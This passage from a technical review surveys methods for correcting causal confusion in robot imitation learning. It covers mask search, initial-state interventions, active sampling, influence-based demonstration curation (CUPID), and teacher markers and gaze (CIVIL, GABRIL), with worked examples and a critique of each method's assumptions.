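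The encoder outputs 512 × 15 × 20 = 153,600 features, and the regression of reward on the mask entries needs at least that many episodes to determine a separate coefficient for each entry. At eight seconds each, those episodes would take about 14 days. Chen and colleagues leave more efficient mask sampling to future work.

The reward also has to be higher for good masks than for bad ones. If the robot searches with all six cubes in place, a mask that keeps them may get as much reward as one that removes them. Taking the cubes away during the search means the robot is already practising under the test conditions.

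De Haan and colleagues needed a disentangled representation. Chen and colleagues argue that this is unnecessary, and prove that an action's direct causes, together with random noise, determine the action even when the features influence each other. But the proof does not show that the search will find those causes. A mask also cannot separate weight from height if a single feature equals W − H, because it must keep or remove both.

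### Choosing where each demonstration starts

When there is no reward to guide a search, an engineer can often still choose how each demonstration begins. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, use this freedom to decide which observed features to hide from the imitator. Let S be a variable of the system's true state, O an observed feature and A an action of the expert. Their method keeps O only if some state variable S satisfies both

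S₁ is dependent on O₁, and S₁ is dependent on A_t for some t from 1 to H.

The subscripts denote time steps, and the expert reacts within H steps. If the expert acts on O, and O reflects the state S, a causal chain runs from S through O to A, and both dependences should appear in the data.

Suppose heavy crates arrive in the afternoon, when the warehouse lamps are on. The time of day then makes the lamps correlate with the crate's weight, which determines how much force the expert uses. The lamps pass both tests, so the method keeps them. If the engineer instead chooses each crate at random, whether the lamps are on no longer depends on the crate's weight, and the method hides them.

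Pfrommer and colleagues prove that the method never hides an observation that causes the expert's actions, and that choosing the initial state reduces the number of irrelevant observations it keeps. The guarantee rests on four stated assumptions:

1. The causal relations are the same at every time step.
2. The expert uses only observations that derive from the underlying state.
3. The expert reacts to any relevant observation within H steps.
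4. The variables have smooth, continuous distributions, which is mainly a technical condition.

It also assumes that the representation is disentangled and that every causal link appears as a statistical dependence. The test for dependence, Hoeffding's D, becomes reliable as the number of independent pairs of values grows. Each demonstration supplies only one initial state, so with a few dozen demonstrations the test could miss a weak but real dependence, and the method would then hide a relevant feature.

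The method is less reliable at removing irrelevant observations than at keeping relevant ones, so it may leave some in. The mask also applies to the whole policy. The grasping robot's height reading affects where the hand goes, so the method keeps it, and the policy can then use it to set grip force as well. Choosing weight and shelf at random would still help, because the new demonstrations would include heavy crates on high shelves.

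### Choosing informative experience

An agent that collects its own data could seek out situations where its hypotheses imply different actions. In the mirrored warehouse, a policy that uses only weight outputs W, and one that uses only height outputs −H. Their disagreement, W + H, is 0 for every ordinary crate and 2 for a heavy crate on a high shelf. An agent that looked for disagreement would therefore put a heavy crate on a high shelf, which random exploration would almost never do.

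*Resolving Causal Confusion in Reinforcement Learning via Robust Exploration* (Lyle et al., 2021) shows that agents can learn spurious correlations when they explore too little, and proposes an exploration strategy that tests causal hypotheses by acting on the environment.

In *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2023), Gupta and colleagues tested whether choosing which examples to train on from a fixed dataset could also help. On datasets designed to be ambiguous, both uniform and active sampling reduced confusion as training progressed, but active sampling needed fewer examples. If 100 of 10,000 recorded transitions separate two cues, a random batch of 64 contains 0.64 of them on average, while active sampling can fill the batch with them. If no recorded transitions separate the cues, no order of sampling helps, which fits what Ding and colleagues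 found when they favoured uncertain transitions.

### Tracing failures back to demonstrations

Choosing examples is harder when nobody knows which cue is spurious. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha et al., 2025) selects demonstrations by their estimated effect on the robot's success. In one task, a real robot arm had to remove a book from a shelf. A horizontal pull worked if the book stood alone, but if another book lay on top, the arm had to pull vertically to keep the upper book from falling. The 120 demonstrations used the two motions equally often, but not against the same backgrounds.

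| Background | Book alone, horizontal pull | Book on top, vertical pull |
|---|---|---|
| White | 60 | 20 |
| Dark | 0 | 40 |

The tests always used the white background and varied the other books slightly. A diffusion policy trained on the original data succeeded in 44% of 25 trials. It often pulled horizontally even though there was a book on top.

Demo-SCORE, an earlier curation method, trains a classifier to tell scenes in successful runs from scenes in failed ones, and keeps the demonstrations that look like successes. Every run here had a white background, so the classifier told successes from failures by the book on top, which was there when runs failed. It therefore gave low scores to the demonstrations with a stacked book, the ones that teach the vertical pull. Discarding the 20 of these with a white background would raise the share of horizontal pulls among white-background demonstrations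 from 75% to 100%.

CUPID instead estimates what the policy would have done if a demonstration had counted for more in training. It uses influence functions, which approximate this effect without retraining. For a recorded step (s, a) and an action a′ that the robot took in state s′ during a test, the influence is

−∇log π(a′ | s′)ᵀ · K⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(s, a),

where ℓ is the imitation loss, the gradients are with respect to the policy's parameters, and K is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A positive value means that giving the recorded step more weight would have made the robot's action more likely. CUPID adds these values over all the steps of a demonstration and a test run, multiplies the sum by +1 if the run succeeded and −1 if it failed, and averages over runs.

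For illustration, suppose 11 runs succeed and 14 fail. A horizontal demonstration with a white background makes the robot's actions more likely by 0.1 in each success and by 0.3 in each failure, so its score is (11 × 0.1 − 14 × 0.3)/25 ≈ −0.12. A vertical demonstration with the same background makes the robot's actions more likely by 0.1 in each success and less likely by 0.2 in each failure, so its score is about +0.16. Removing the lowest-scoring demonstrations then weakens the correlation between white backgrounds and horizontal motion. If 40 of the 60 horizontal demonstrations were removed, 20 horizontal and 20 vertical demonstrations with a white background would remain.

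After curation with CUPID, the policy's success rate was 84%, up 40 points. With 25 trials per policy, that gain is about three standard errors. Methods that favour smooth, predictable demonstrations brought almost no improvement, because horizontal pulls vary less than vertical ones and so look like better data.

CUPID does not need successful runs either. In another task, a robot had to tuck a bin under a shelf, and Agia and colleagues changed the bin's mass distribution. The original policy always slid the bin and failed. Removing or adding demonstrations according to their influence produced policies that more often lifted the bin into position first and succeeded in 84% to 88% of trials.

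The influence estimates are approximate because they describe small changes in the weight of one demonstration, whereas curation may remove half the dataset. The ranking also ignores how demonstrations interact. For diffusion policies, Agia and colleagues also had to replace the probability of an action with a quantity that is easier to compute. In simulation, the rankings settled after 25 to 50 test runs on two tasks and 50 to 100 on a harder one. Computing them for a full dataset takes about as much computation as training the policy, and the engineer still has to decide how many demonstrations to remove.

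Most importantly, the tests must include situations where the cue misleads the robot. If the tests had shown only single books against white backgrounds and stacked books against dark ones, the original policy might have succeeded every time, leaving no failures to trace. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) combines the method with monitors that check for erratic behaviour and stalled progress while a robot is working. The monitor for erratic behaviour might miss a robot that pulls the wrong way smoothly.

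### Asking people what matters

A demonstrator usually knows why they acted, and telling the robot may be quicker than arranging new scenes. The alternative is to infer the reason from the data. In *TransMASK*, Parekh, Culbertson and Losey train a mask on the robot's features together with the policy, without extra labels. They reason that relevant features correlate more strongly with the expert's actions and so receive larger gradients. This can filter out background clutter, and they report about 9% higher success than the next best method when the environment changed. But if height exactly matches weight in the data, both features receive gradients of the same size, which provide no basis for keeping weight and masking out height.

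Dai and colleagues let the teacher provide the missing information. In their method, CIVIL, the teacher sticks small markers on relevant objects and names others aloud while demonstrating. Training then has two phases:

1. One part of the encoder learns to output the markers' positions. Software blacks out everything except the marked and named objects, and the rest of the encoder learns whatever else in the remaining image helps to predict the expert's actions.
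2. A second encoder learns to produce the same features from the full image, so the finished robot needs neither markers nor speech.

Dai and colleagues tested CIVIL on a real robot arm, using demonstrations with deliberately planted correlations. For example, a yellow cup always stood behind the button the robot had to press, and a bowl always stood in front of the cup it had to pick up. During testing, the researchers moved these other objects at random. With 10 or 20 demonstrations per task, CIVIL succeeded more often in all four tasks than a method given images of the relevant objects cut out from the scene and one given language instructions.

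In simulation, CIVIL almost always picked up a block from the centre of a table after training on 120 demonstrations with the block on the left or right, while the other methods succeeded less than 20% of the time. However, CIVIL had also trained on images of randomly arranged scenes labelled with the block's position but not the expert's actions. Some of its advantage may come from these labels. In the one simulated task without such data, plain behavior cloning also performed well.

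In the user study, ten participants taught the robot to put a cup under a coffee machine, spending five minutes on each method. In that time, they gave about 11 demonstrations without markers and speech and about 9 with them. Dai and colleagues then trained each method on seven minutes of the pooled data, which came to 15 demonstrations for behavior cloning and 13 for CIVIL. CIVIL succeeded in over 77% of trials and behavior cloning in about 40%.

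That result suggests that explanations help more than a few extra demonstrations, but it is only indirect evidence about spurious cues. The other objects were placed randomly during training, and much of the difference came from picking up the cup, which always started in the same position. Behavior cloning failed to pick it up in 48% of trials, compared with 15% for CIVIL. Eight of the ten participants had also worked with robots before.

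Dai and colleagues' formula gives every coefficient the same variance however many features there are, so the data needed to keep the total squared error constant grow in proportion to the number of features. The formula therefore does not support their further claim that the data a robot needs grow exponentially with the number of features, which would make masking extremely valuable.

Gaze can convey similar information without any deliberate explanation. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, recorded where people looked during 1,160 minutes of Atari play and 71 minutes of simulated driving. For each frame they draw a soft spot around the point of gaze, and add fainter, wider spots for where the person looked shortly before and after. The policy minimises

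imitation loss + λ · gaze loss,

where the gaze loss is the mean squared difference between this map and the encoder's own activity across the image, and λ sets its importance. The policy needs no eye tracker after training.

Some of the Atari images showed the previous action, as in the experiments of de Haan and colleagues. GABRIL's improvement over behavior cloning was 179% larger than the next best method's in Atari and 76% larger in driving. If the next best method gained 10 points, GABRIL would gain about 28 in Atari and 18 in driving.

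The theory behind GABRIL assumes that irrelevant features never affect where the expert looks. If the policy's features could also be recovered from the gaze map alone, irrelevant features would not affect the policy. Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition holds in practice, because experts get distracted and a policy needs more information than where the expert looks.

Gaze and markers are also limited because they show where to look but not which property matters. If heavier crates are darker, the robot can still set its force by colour even when the expert's gaze directs it to the crate. A marker on the crate could even make matters worse for the grasping robot, because the marker's position includes the crate's height. Dai and colleagues suggest that teachers could also use other sensors, such as pressure sensors to convey the force each object needs.

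### What each method needs in advance

| Method | What people must know or provide | What it cannot correct |
|---|---|---|
| New combinations, real or simulated | Which factors to vary | Correlations with factors that nobody varied |
| Chosen starting states (Pfrommer and colleagues) | Control of the initial state, and features that represent separate factors | A cue that another part of the action needs |
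| Mask search (Chen and colleagues) | A reward, and trials where the cue misleads the robot | Features that mix relevant and irrelevant factors |
| Curation by influence (Agia and colleagues) | Trials where the cue misleads the robot, labelled as successes or failures | Combinations missing from the available demonstrations |
| Markers and speech (Dai and colleagues) | Which objects matter | Misleading properties of those objects |
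| Gaze (Banayeeanzade and colleagues) | Eye tracking during the demonstrations | Misleading properties of whatever the expert looks at |
| Learned mask (Parekh and colleagues) | Features that represent separate factors | A cue that predicts the action as well as the relevant feature does |

An engineer who suspects a particular factor can vary it directly, which is the simplest option if the factor is easy to change. Mask search and curation can work even when the engineer has no particular factor in mind, but only after the robot has met conditions that expose its mistake. Agia and colleagues propose connecting the two approaches by studying what the most influential demonstrations have in common and using the findings to instruct the people who record new ones.
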